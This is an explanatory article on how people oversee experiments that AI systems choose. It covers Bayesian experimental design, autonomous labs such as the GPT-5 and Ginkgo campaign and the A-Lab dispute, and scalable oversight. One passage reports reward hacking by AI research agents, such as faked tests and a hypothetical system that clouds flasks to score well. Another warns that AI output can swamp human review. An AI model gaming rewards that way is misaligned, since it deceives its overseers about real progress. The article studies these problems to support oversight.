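# Oversight of AI-chosen experiments when humans cannot judge the hypothesis in advance

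## Why is an experiment chosen by an AI hard to oversee?

Overseeing AI-chosen experiments means deciding whether an experiment should go ahead when an AI system, rather than a scientist, has picked it. People face this decision in laboratories where software directs robots, and in AI companies, where software agents run many of the experiments that go into the next model. The person in charge often cannot tell beforehand whether the experiment's hypothesis is right, whether the result will justify the resources used, or whether the experiment is dangerous.

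Suppose a laboratory keeps a strain of yeast that has begun to grow slowly. One hypothesis, meaning a proposed explanation that an experiment could count for or against, is that the yeast can no longer make a certain amino acid. Another is that the incubator is too warm. Experiment selection is the choice of what to try next, such as feeding the yeast the amino acid or moving a flask to a cooler incubator. It is separate from carrying out the experiment (pipetting, waiting, measuring how cloudy the flask has become) and from interpreting the result. In a closed loop, software chooses the experiment, a robot does the pipetting, and the growth reading goes back to the software for the next choice. A campaign is a series of experiments in which earlier results shape later choices, such as two weeks of feeding tests that narrow twenty candidate amino acids down to one.

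Machines have worked in roughly this way for two decades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot system that studied the genes of baker's yeast. Adam represented competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, applied the same loop to early-stage drug discovery, and King traces today's autonomous laboratories (also called self-driving laboratories) back to this loop. King calls a laboratory autonomous only if the system itself selects and interprets the experiments, which excludes a robot that works through a chemist's list.

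*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that Adam's line of machines logged their hypotheses and the origin of each result in machine-readable form, so anyone could trace a claim back to its grounds. Overseers have this advantage less often now. Most newer systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text. Such a model can propose an experiment in any field and give a fluent reason for it, but nothing in the technology guarantees that an explicit list of rival hypotheses lies behind the proposal or that anyone has checked the reason.

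### Value and risk

An overseer looking at a proposed experiment faces two unknowns. The value of the experiment is what it will teach or produce, set against what it costs. Its risk is the harm it could do. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) puts both into one rule for autonomous laboratories, under which the next experiment is the one with the highest score on

expected usefulness + η × information − λ × cost − κ × risk.

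"Information" here means expected information gain, which is how much the experiment should reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The Greek letters are the weights on each term.

The rule is a good summary of what matters, but to use it, an overseer still needs somebody to estimate the risk and choose κ. Because the rule adds its terms, a large enough expected gain in information can also outweigh a danger. Judging an experiment's value takes different knowledge from judging its risk. A biologist may see at once that feeding amino acids to yeast is harmless and have no idea whether it will explain the slow growth. With an untried mixture of reactive chemicals, everyone may agree that the result would be informative while nobody is sure how hot the flask will get. A mistake about value usually wastes time and materials, which a laboratory can absorb, but the harm from a mistake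 about risk may be impossible to undo.

Laboratories have traditionally handled part of the risk during the experiment. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for autonomous laboratories, notes that conventional safety rules rely on a trained person being in the room. A chemist can recognise the signs that a reaction is about to overheat uncontrollably and intervene. Without a chemist present, that last chance to correct a bad choice is lost unless sensors and interlocks replace it, so more of the judgement has to happen before the experiment starts.

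### Before the run and after it

Before the run, an overseer has the proposal, the stated reason for it and the record of earlier experiments. Afterwards the overseer also has a result, which makes some questions much easier to answer, such as whether the yeast grew. King adds that measurements may be noisy, but the physical world is not trying to deceive the scientist.

Reviewers need to see how the work was done, but developers often don't release enough to show it. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems, most of them in computing, for the materials a reviewer would want. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had random seeds or execution traces available that would let someone reproduce a run. The same share reported any method for checking that a finding was new. Nine systems ran a closed loop, but in seven the loop was only mechanical re-running.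 Only one of the nine included an outside check on its results, and it predates language-model agents. The sample is small, and Ding and colleagues treat their figures on novelty checks and autonomy as indications of direction, because two people coding the same systems agreed less often on those measures than on what developers had released.

Even a perfectly documented result does not show whether the experiment was a good choice, because good experiments sometimes find nothing and poor ones sometimes succeed by luck. An overseer who learns from the result that an experiment was dangerous has also learned it too late to stop it. Approval beforehand therefore matters a great deal, even though the overseer knows least at that point.

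### Why a person may be unable to judge beforehand

Sometimes the overseer lacks the relevant knowledge. A materials scientist in charge of a general-purpose robotic laboratory may receive a proposal in enzyme chemistry and be unable to judge it. The usual remedy is to consult someone who can, which adds a delay and a fee.

In other cases nobody has the knowledge yet. This is normal in research, since a laboratory that already knew the answer would have little reason to run the experiment. Specialists are less help here. They can judge whether the plan is competent and whether it resembles earlier experiments that worked, but they cannot tell whether the hypothesis is true, and they can judge only roughly whether another experiment would have taught more.

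Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that designing the best experiment has no right answer. Jiao called it a "hard-hard problem" because a good design is difficult both to produce and to check. Jiao's team was about to let the language model GPT-5 design experiments for a robotic laboratory, so it chose a protein that glows green to make at least the measurement quick and unambiguous. The outcome is then easy to score, but the score does not show whether a better experiment than the one proposed was available.

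An AI can also propose experiments faster than people can review them. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) reports a closed-loop campaign in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal rather than only answering questions) ran 151 experiments on live hardware in 20.8 hours, or about one every eight minutes. A physicist might be able to assess any one of them but not keep up with them all. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that a team of agents can make thousands of decisions between human checks, and cites a warning by Mitchell and colleagues that such a stream of decisions can reduce review to routine approval.

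One response is to approve a range of experiments at once. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran measurements to search for the best way to make an organic dye. A researcher approved the campaign's limits once, including its objective, the instrument method, the number of measurements and the samples the agent could use, and the agent needed no further sign-off within those limits. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. This approach solves the problem of pace by moving human judgement earlier, but the overseer must then be confident about every experiment the limits permit. That confidence is reasonable for measurements on samples already in a plate, but it would be much harder to reach if the agent could also invent new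 reactions.

People disagree about which obstacle will arise first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that output exceeds what experts can understand. Their evidence comes from open-source AI software, where the amount of code has grown and reviewers' comments per line have fallen, so it supports the claim best for AI research. In a laboratory, the time needed to grow cells or wait for a reaction limits the pace of experiments. Having more AI systems do the review would help it keep pace, but *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) cautions that automated reviewers may reproduce errors similar to those they are supposed to catch.

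### Scalable oversight, reward and stakes

AI researchers call the general form of this difficulty scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. The term also covers proposed methods for letting a person or a weaker AI supervise work they could not evaluate unaided. The judge is whoever decides whether to accept a claim or proposal.

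In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, who weighs the arguments and so does not have to solve the problem alone. Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones that the judge can check. Process supervision rewards an AI for steps that an overseer judges to be good. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank debate against checking steps for agents in practical use. The evidence for checking steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a single step often has a verifiable answer, but a step in a research plan, such as "test the cheaper reagent first", often has none.

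A reward is the score that a training process uses to make some behaviour more frequent. Process supervision scores the steps a system takes, whereas an outcome reward scores the measured result, however the system reached it. Either score stands in for something people want, and a system can score well without doing what the score was meant to capture, which is called reward hacking. Bodkin and colleagues list examples from AI research such as incomplete implementations and faked tests. In the yeast laboratory, a system rewarded for cloudy flasks could learn to add something that clouds the liquid. A reward for confirmed hypotheses might do subtler damage by favouring experiments whose answer is already obvious. Every result would be genuine, but the system would have chosen the wrong experiments.

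How much any of this matters depends on how much damage a wrong decision can do. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a situation as low-stakes when no small group of decisions matters much. Average behaviour over a long period is then what matters, and if a system starts to choose badly, its developers can gather new data and retrain it before the losses add up. Christiano also gives a mathematical version, which bounds the total loss compared with a well-behaved system. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions, or even one, can cause unacceptable damage, so good average behaviour is not enough.

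By this definition, feeding tests on ordinary yeast are low-stakes, but an experiment that might make a virus spread more easily is not. The stakes of much research between these two are uncertain, and Christiano's distinction doesn't remove the original problem there, because someone must judge an experiment's risk before knowing that it is low-stakes. Engineers can sometimes resolve this uncertainty by restricting the AI's environment. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the data centre is reset. They argue that this would plausibly keep the stakes low. Low-stakes research can still cause harm over time. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate through many small changes, none of which people understand, and a long series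 of experiments built on unexamined choices could go wrong in the same gradual way.

### How much research AI already does

The most detailed public figures come from AI research itself. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain some of the rise. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

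These percentages count finished tasks and don't measure the agents' part in deciding which tasks were worth doing. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up a minimal share. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). So people at OpenAI still made most of the large choices in 2026, while agents took over more of the work of carrying them out. That work involves many smaller choices about what to run, and by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

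Little has been published on overseeing an AI's choice of experiments. Bodkin and colleagues know of no literature on how human overseers could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces, and no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The available evidence therefore comes from several fields that seldom cite one another: the statistics of experimental design, laboratory automation, AI alignment research, and the committees that review hazardous biology.

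## How does a machine decide which experiment to run next?

Statisticians developed a formal way to choose experiments long before laboratories had robots to run them. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) took a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and used it to rate experiments by how much they were expected to reduce uncertainty. Lindley had in mind research that aims to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. The rating later became known as expected information gain, and the field around it as Bayesian experimental design, after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when a result comes in.

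To use the rating, an experimenter needs a list of hypotheses and a prior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis before the experiment. The experimenter must also state how likely each possible result would be if a given hypothesis were true. These likelihoods can come from a formula, a simulation, or a forecast by a person or a model. The uncertainty about the hypotheses is their entropy,

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ),

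where θ stands for the hypotheses and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For an experiment ξ with result y, the expected information gain is

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E_y[ H(θ | y, ξ) ],

which is the uncertainty now minus the uncertainty that will remain, on average, once the result is in. The formula averages over results because nobody knows yet which one will occur.

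Suppose the yeast laboratory considers its two explanations for slow growth, a missing amino acid and a warm incubator, equally likely. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is then 1 bit. Test A comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the amino acid is missing and 0.1 if the incubator is at fault, so the overall probability of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability of the amino-acid explanation to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. A negative result favours the incubator just as strongly, so either result reduces the uncertainty by 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits.

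Test B is a noisier assay that comes out positive with probability 0.6 under the amino-acid hypothesis and 0.4 under the other. One run leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty, a gain of only 0.03 bits. To reach the confidence that one run of test A provides, the laboratory would have to repeat test B until one result outnumbered the other by six.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) write the formula in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret, as the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true hypothesis were known. An experiment is therefore informative when its result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the true hypothesis. A very noisy measurement doesn't meet the second condition, because its result would be hard to predict even for that person. King points out that an experiment also teaches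 little when every hypothesis predicts its result equally well, even if the prediction comes true.

### From one experiment to a campaign

After each result, software can treat the revised probabilities as the new prior and score the remaining experiments again. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues report in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) that this usually works better than fixing the whole series in advance. They treat active learning as a special case, where each "experiment" obtains a label for one more example in a machine-learning dataset. Labels cost money, so the software selects the examples whose labels should be most informative.

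King led the work on the yeast robot Adam, published in 2009, and calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* notes that Adam was a specialised system that relied on a great deal of human-built infrastructure. An explicit list of hypotheses is much easier to write for one area of yeast genetics than for biology in general.

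Picking the highest score at every step can still produce a poor series of experiments. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that a laboratory sometimes has to run an experiment with little immediate gain before it can run a very informative one. Recalibrating the growth sensor, for example, reveals nothing about why the yeast grows slowly, but every later reading depends on it. An overseer who compared scores one experiment at a time might refuse the recalibration.

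The scores also take a lot of computation, so the number an overseer sees is often an estimate. The software has to work out the revised beliefs for each possible result, then average over all the results. Rainforth and colleagues describe this nested calculation as a long-standing obstacle to using the method, although newer techniques have greatly reduced the computation needed.

### Searching for the best result

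Many laboratories want the highest yield or the strongest alloy and have less interest in the explanation. For them the usual method is Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a surrogate, which is a cheap statistical model that predicts the outcome of every untried recipe and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. An acquisition rule then turns the prediction and its uncertainty into one score. A common rule is the upper confidence bound,

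score(x) = μ(x) + β × σ(x),

where μ is the predicted outcome for recipe x, σ is the uncertainty and β is a number that somebody sets.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a yield of 70% with an uncertainty of 2 points for a recipe close to earlier ones, and 60% with an uncertainty of 10 points for an unfamiliar recipe. With β at 0.5, the scores are 71 and 65, so the software exploits by picking the familiar recipe. With β at 2, the scores are 74 and 80, so it explores by picking the unfamiliar one. Another rule, expected improvement, averages the amount by which a recipe might beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. A greedy rule ignores the uncertainty and picks the recipe with the highest predicted yield.

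Optimisation and learning can favour different experiments. If two explanations predict different kinds of failure, an experiment that is sure to give a bad yield may be the best way to tell them apart, but an optimiser would not choose it. The choice of β also affects safety, because a high value steers the system towards recipes for which its model's predictions are most uncertain, and the chemist may know little about them too. These rules do not account for harm, so researchers have developed safe Bayesian optimisation, which also limits where the system may explore.

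### What the score gives an overseer

An explicit score gives the overseer a reason for each choice, and a person can dispute its parts. A biologist who doesn't know why the yeast is slow may still know that a warm incubator often produces false positives in test A. If the false positive rate is actually 0.4 rather than 0.1, the expected gain drops from 0.53 to 0.21 bits. The biologist can make this correction without judging either hypothesis.

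However, the calculation assumes that one of the listed hypotheses is true. Suppose the yeast is slow because bacteria have contaminated the culture, which neither hypothesis mentions. Test A still gets its high score of 0.53 bits, because the formula includes only the two listed hypotheses. Whichever result comes back, the laboratory will be 90% confident in a false explanation, and the test will not have helped it learn why the yeast is slow.

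*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) states the problem formally. The usual score measures how much an experiment should reveal about the true values of a model's parameters, but if the model is wrong, no such values exist. Rainforth and colleagues add that a campaign can make the error worse, because the software also uses the faulty model to choose which data to collect. In their extreme example, the model is a straight line. The most informative places to measure a line's slope are always the two ends of the range, so the software never takes measurements in the middle, which would show that the relationship is curved. They also warn that adaptive campaigns can occasionally get stuck on nearly identical experiments.

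King argues that this is normal in science, since its models are provisional approximations and the list of hypotheses seldom contains the whole truth. King advises continuing to check whether any of the hypotheses fits the results well, not only which one fits best. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes two companion scores, one that favours experiments whose results hold up when the model is somewhat wrong and another that favours experiments likely to expose the error. Such checks can show that the list is missing something, but somebody still has to think of the missing hypothesis, such as the bacteria.

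### Auditing the choice

Even with the right hypotheses, an experiment can rank first because of a lucky estimate. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) presents a tool to detect this. The setting is machine-learning troubleshooting, where a policy (a rule for choosing experiments) has to identify which of six known configurations a training set-up has. Several of the configurations contain a planted fault, such as corrupted labels. The policy chooses interventions, or probes, such as halving the training data, and observes how the model's error changes.

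The policy needs to know how each configuration would respond to each probe, and it estimates this from pilot runs. Training results vary with the random seed, so a probe may look informative by chance. Guo scores a probe e by how much the predicted responses disagree,

V(e) = Σ p_h (m_h,e − m̄_e)²,

where p_h is the current probability of configuration h, m_h,e is its average response to the probe, and m̄_e is the probability-weighted average over all configurations. Like test A, a high-scoring probe is one for which the rival explanations make very different predictions. ProbeAudit runs the configurations on matching seeds, so that shared luck cancels out, and calculates a lower and an upper limit for every probe's score.

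The audit then gives a proposed probe one of three verdicts. With a tolerance of 10%, the probe is *supported* if its lower limit exceeds 90% of every rival's upper limit. It is *contradicted* if its upper limit falls below 90% of at least one rival's lower limit. Otherwise, the pilot runs cannot settle the matter and the probe is *unresolved*, which does not count as an error.

Guo first tested how often the pilot runs could certify a policy's own choice, using 167,328 stored training runs. The tool certified 48.1% of 1,920 decisions when it concentrated its pilot runs on the leading probe and its closest rival, and 38.1% when it spread the same number of runs evenly. No certificate was wrong when checked against two sets of held-out runs. The rate varied widely between datasets. The tool certified 1 of 240 decisions on one small, noisy dataset and 239 of 240 on another. Uncertified choices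 were also often good. Under the concentrated approach, the top-ranked probe scored on average less than 1% below the best available.

In a separate test, Guo audited four policies from the outside. Two were serious selection rules, one of them based on expected information gain. The third chose at random, and the fourth deliberately picked the probe with the least disagreement. With the largest pilot budget in the main test, the most sensitive version of the audit contradicted 121 of the 960 deliberately bad choices. It supported 83 random choices but none made by the serious rules. Guo attributes this to one situation that recurred throughout the test, in which the best-looking probe was noisy, while two slightly weaker probes had steadier measurements and were easier to certify. An overseer who approved only supported experiments would have allowed some random choices and blocked every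 choice made by the serious rules.

The certificates also depend on conditions staying the same between the pilot runs and the real experiment. Guo simulated calibration drift, in which those conditions change. The share of simulated worlds in which the limits contained all the true scores fell from 100% to 56% under moderate drift and to 7.5% under strong drift. The tool still issued certificates in 170 of 200 worlds. Only five were wrong, but the guarantee no longer had a basis, and nothing in a certificate would have alerted the overseer.

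Guo also warns that a reliable ranking can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. On one noisy set of handwritten digits, the policy that maximised disagreement found the planted fault in 84.3% of cases, compared with 92.3% for expected information gain using the same pilot runs. The amount of noise differed between configurations, but the disagreement score ignores this, so a probe could rank first on that score with full statistical support and still be a poor way to find the fault.

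Guo audited only scripted policies, although the software can also accept a language model. The method suits AI research better than most laboratory work, because a programmer can easily build a training set-up with each suspected fault and run it dozens of times, while a biologist would need yeast cultures with each suspected problem.

### How language-model agents choose

Many research agents built on language models have no explicit calculation to audit. Filbry and colleagues observe that current "AI scientist" systems judge hypotheses by task-specific rules of thumb or experimental scores, and don't track the probabilities of competing explanations. In tests that included a guessing game and an invented protein-classification task, they found that language models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs directly. Models that could reason at length and run code came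 close to the correct probabilities, even in problems with no exact solution. So agents seem to lack these probabilities more because of how developers build them than because the models can't compute them.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, a November 2026 paper, describe a system with a score of its own. Pro² Agent does machine-learning research. It keeps a list of problems that may be limiting performance, with candidate solutions for each and a belief score between 0 and 1 for each solution. Its next experiment is the one with the highest

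priority = belief / (previous attempts on that problem + 1).

If a solution has a belief of 0.8 but the agent has already tried to solve that problem three times, the belief is divided by four, giving a priority of 0.2. An untried idea with a belief of 0.3 keeps a priority of 0.3, so the agent tries it first. This division stops the agent from spending its whole budget on one difficult problem.

An overseer can easily check this arithmetic, but it measures something different from Lindley's. The belief is confidence that a solution will help, so the rule favours experiments that are expected to succeed over those that would separate rival explanations. After an experiment, the belief rises by a fixed amount if the improvement reached its target and falls by a fixed amount if it didn't, whereas Bayes' rule would change it more after a more surprising result. The agent can also rescore waiting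 ideas using what it has learned. A separate reviewer agent checks that each experiment changes only one thing, apart from unavoidable adjustments, which makes the results easier to interpret.

On 75 past machine-learning competitions, the whole system reached a medal-winning score in 70.7% within 24 hours, matching the best reported result, and in 76.0% within 48 hours. These figures don't measure how much the priority rule contributed.

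Other agents give their reasons in prose. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested whether such reasons lead to informative experiments. Each of ten language models received 200 simulated chemical reactions, each following one of 20 known mechanisms. A model had five rounds to choose starting concentrations and work out the mechanism. The three strongest models beat both a fixed, evenly spread set of experiments and a form of Bayesian optimisation. A reference method that simulated every mechanism and approximated expected information gain beat them all.

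Weaker models usually knew which mechanisms remained plausible but had trouble designing a useful test to tell them apart. In one case, two attempts identified the same candidate mechanisms. One starved the reaction of its starting material, because one mechanism would then stall while two others would keep going. The other added more product, which had little to do with the difference it was supposed to reveal. A chemist who read both explanations closely could see that the second test didn't fit its purpose, but fluent writing can hide this kind of mismatch. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the models to spell out their reasoning in four steps, all nine wrote more specific predictions, but none became measurably better at finding the mechanism.

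Some researchers combine the two approaches. In one mode described in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a language model chooses among expected improvement, upper confidence bound and greedy selection, sets the rule's parameters, and can exclude particular candidates. The overseer again has a named rule to review, along with the model's discretionary choices.

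*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026), released in October 2026, is the broadest test of agents' choices on real laboratory data. It contains six campaigns from biology, chemistry and materials science. An agent orders experiments in batches and receives measurements, which come from published records in five campaigns and from a simulation in the sixth. It can test at most 11% of the available options. To pass, the agent must find enough good designs and deliver a model that ranks unseen designs well.

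Ten combinations of model and agent software made 180 attempts, and 51 passed. GPT-6 Astra did best at 72%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 67%. Among the 129 failures, 29 missed only the discovery requirement, 34 missed only the learning requirement, and 66 missed both. The results might somewhat overstate the models' ability, since the models may have seen the published data in training.

Few of the failures looked like random guessing. By the second round, even unsuccessful attempts picked good designs at 2.0 to 7.6 times the random rate. Many of them searched too narrowly. In a campaign to improve an enzyme, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good variants, enough to meet the quantity target, but they were largely near-duplicates and covered 142 distinct families when the campaign required 175. In a search for magnetic alloys with two separate promising regions, 9 of 30 attempts never reached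 the second region. Wen and Liu could reconstruct these choices because the laboratory software recorded every order in a log that the agents could not alter.

An explicit rule did not guarantee a good campaign either. In one campaign, a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene, Wen and Liu also ran the Bayesian-optimisation procedure from the original study. The procedure produced a model that met the learning requirement but found only 57% of the good catalysts it needed to find.

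## What do autonomous laboratories leave to the AI, and what do people still check?

*Autonomous Science Bench* tested agents mostly on stored data. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, described a campaign of experiments on real equipment in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots and gave it the single goal of making green fluorescent protein, which Jiao's team at OpenAI had picked, as cheaply as possible. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, needs no living cells. A technician or robot mixes DNA with machinery extracted from bacteria, adds salts, sugars, amino acids and other reagents, and the mixture produces the protein that the DNA encodes.

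### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign

GPT-5 began each round by designing plates, which are plastic trays with 384 small wells. Each design contained 78 recipes, with four wells per recipe to show how much identical mixtures varied. The other wells held reference samples and controls.

Software then checked every design against a schema, a set of rules covering the plate's layout, its controls, the number of repeats, the available reagents and the permitted volumes. Some designs failed, so Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. Other software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the robots, which dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm (usually for 20 hours) and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the protein yields, wrote a notebook entry about the patterns it found, and designed the next plates.

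GPT-5 chose experiments within limits that people had set. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, and people decided which reagents to stock, so GPT-5 could not introduce a hazardous chemical on its own.

The schema checked that the robots could run a plate, but it could miss plates that made no scientific sense. In one design, GPT-5 changed a required buffer volume to fit in other reagents, so the wells received more liquid than the experiment allowed. Smith and colleagues added a rule to prevent a repeat. In a later design, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well received only glucose and ribose. That plate could not have made any protein, but it passed the check and the robots ran it. Smith and colleagues discovered both errors only after the runs. They found no others as serious among 480 plates, but they counted only fundamental design errors, not plates that yielded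 little information.

They also had a second language model act as a senior scientist and score each valid design before it ran. They could not establish that the scores helped. Some of the best recipes came from low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds that used no scores. Other things also changed between rounds, so this was not a controlled test of AI review.

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. Both figures for the new recipe come from 2-millilitre tubes, which people used to retest promising recipes by hand. In the robots' small wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, the same recipe yielded about a tenth as much. The $698 figure was calculated from the earlier group's published numbers, so the two recipes were not tested side by side.

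Part of the saving came from Ginkgo's standard protocol rather than from GPT-5's choices. DNA and cell extract account for more than 90% of the older recipe's cost. The protocol fixed extract at 25%, down from 30% in the older recipe, and DNA at 5 units, down from 8.7. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that gave a high yield with less of each.

Published counts of the campaign's size differ. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 reactions. Smith and colleagues give roughly the same totals in their discussion, but their results section gives 480 plates and 29,527 recipes. Both counts appear in the same version of the paper, so neither corrects the other. The smaller count is easier to rely on because the plate counts for the six rounds total 480, while the larger count has no breakdown.

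### What people changed along the way

| Round | Plates | Review of valid designs | Main changes by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Second language model | Reworked the stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | Second language model | Began buying reagents that GPT-5 suggested |
| 2 | 64 | Second language model | Afterwards, changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract |
| 3 | 48 | None | Gave GPT-5 web access, analysis tools, the rival recipe and fuller data |
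| 4 | 62 | None | Kept a similar set-up |
| 5 | 128 | Rubric by human experts | Introduced the rubric |

GPT-5 helped to expose a problem with the stock solutions when it noted in its early notebook entries that wells with the same recipe differed by more than 40%. To solve it, Ginkgo's staff had to test liquids at the bench. They diluted some solutions so that the dispenser could handle them accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17%.

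GPT-5 also suggested so many new reagents that Smith and colleagues had it rank them. They bought the ones that were commercially available and added them to the permitted list. Most of the enzymes it suggested could not be bought, so those ideas remained untested.

Performance jumped in round 3, just after people had changed the DNA template and the extract, and as GPT-5 received new tools and data. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that this makes the gains hard to attribute. An overseer therefore can't tell from the price per gram whether GPT-5 chooses experiments well. That would require comparing GPT-5 with another method, or a human team, using the same extract, reagents and number of plates.

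Ideas are hard to judge before they are tested, as one reagent shows. GPT-5 left nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, off its ranked list of reagents to add. It tried nicotinamide anyway, and all six top recipes contained it. If people had restricted the campaign to the AI's stated priorities, they would have excluded nicotinamide.

The case is weaker as an example of discovery because the rival recipe that GPT-5 received in round 3 already contained nicotinamide. The amount of nicotinamide in the six top recipes also varied tenfold, so its presence in all of them doesn't show how much it contributed.

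GPT-5's explanations need similar care. In GPT-5's analysis, for example, mixtures with the compound spermidine yielded about twice as much protein as those without it. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes received spermidine, and those recipes may have been better in other ways. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say they need further experiments. They also tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, and only six reached a level visible in a standard test.

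### The A-Lab dispute

A misreading of finished experiments at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab led to a public dispute. The A-Lab makes inorganic powders. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, then measure the product by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks characteristic of its crystal structure. An algorithm analyses the pattern, decides whether the synthesis worked and, if it didn't, adjusts the conditions for another attempt. Its interpretation therefore affects which experiments the lab runs next, because if it wrongly decides that a synthesis worked, the lab stops trying to make a material it has not made.

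The original version of the A-Lab team's paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (*Nature*, November 2023), claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton and University College London then checked the published X-ray diffraction patterns one by one. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that none of the materials was new.

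Their main objection concerns how the atoms are arranged. A crystal is ordered if each metal has its own regular positions, and disordered if different metals share positions at random. Many of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of known disordered materials, so the team needed evidence of order to claim it had made the ordered versions.

For one magnesium nickel oxide, the ordered structure should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak, so Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made a well-studied blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Diffraction could hardly have settled another case, a compound containing tin and antimony. The two elements scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of the compound have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab had probably remade a relative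 of Naples yellow, a pigment known since ancient Egypt.

The critics found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 samples that the team had classed as full successes. Evidence of order was missing for 24 of them. For 18, the proposed structure fitted the measured pattern very poorly. In eight cases, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it predicted, and three compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals. These groups overlap. The critics had to recover the measurements from published graphs, and they don't present their own fits as definitive.

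The same problem can arise in the yeast laboratory when bacteria are missing from the list of possible explanations. The A-Lab team took its targets from a database that contains no disordered compounds, so the database could not supply the most likely alternative. Leeman and colleagues recommend checking whether any known material explains a pattern before concluding that a new one does. A match with the hoped-for structure is not enough, because several structures can produce the same pattern.

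Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues formally replied in 2026 in *Author Correction*, writing that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers examined the work. The team removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the platform's training data. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they upheld 36 and judged four inconclusive from diffraction alone. The abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* now reports 36 compounds from 57 targets.

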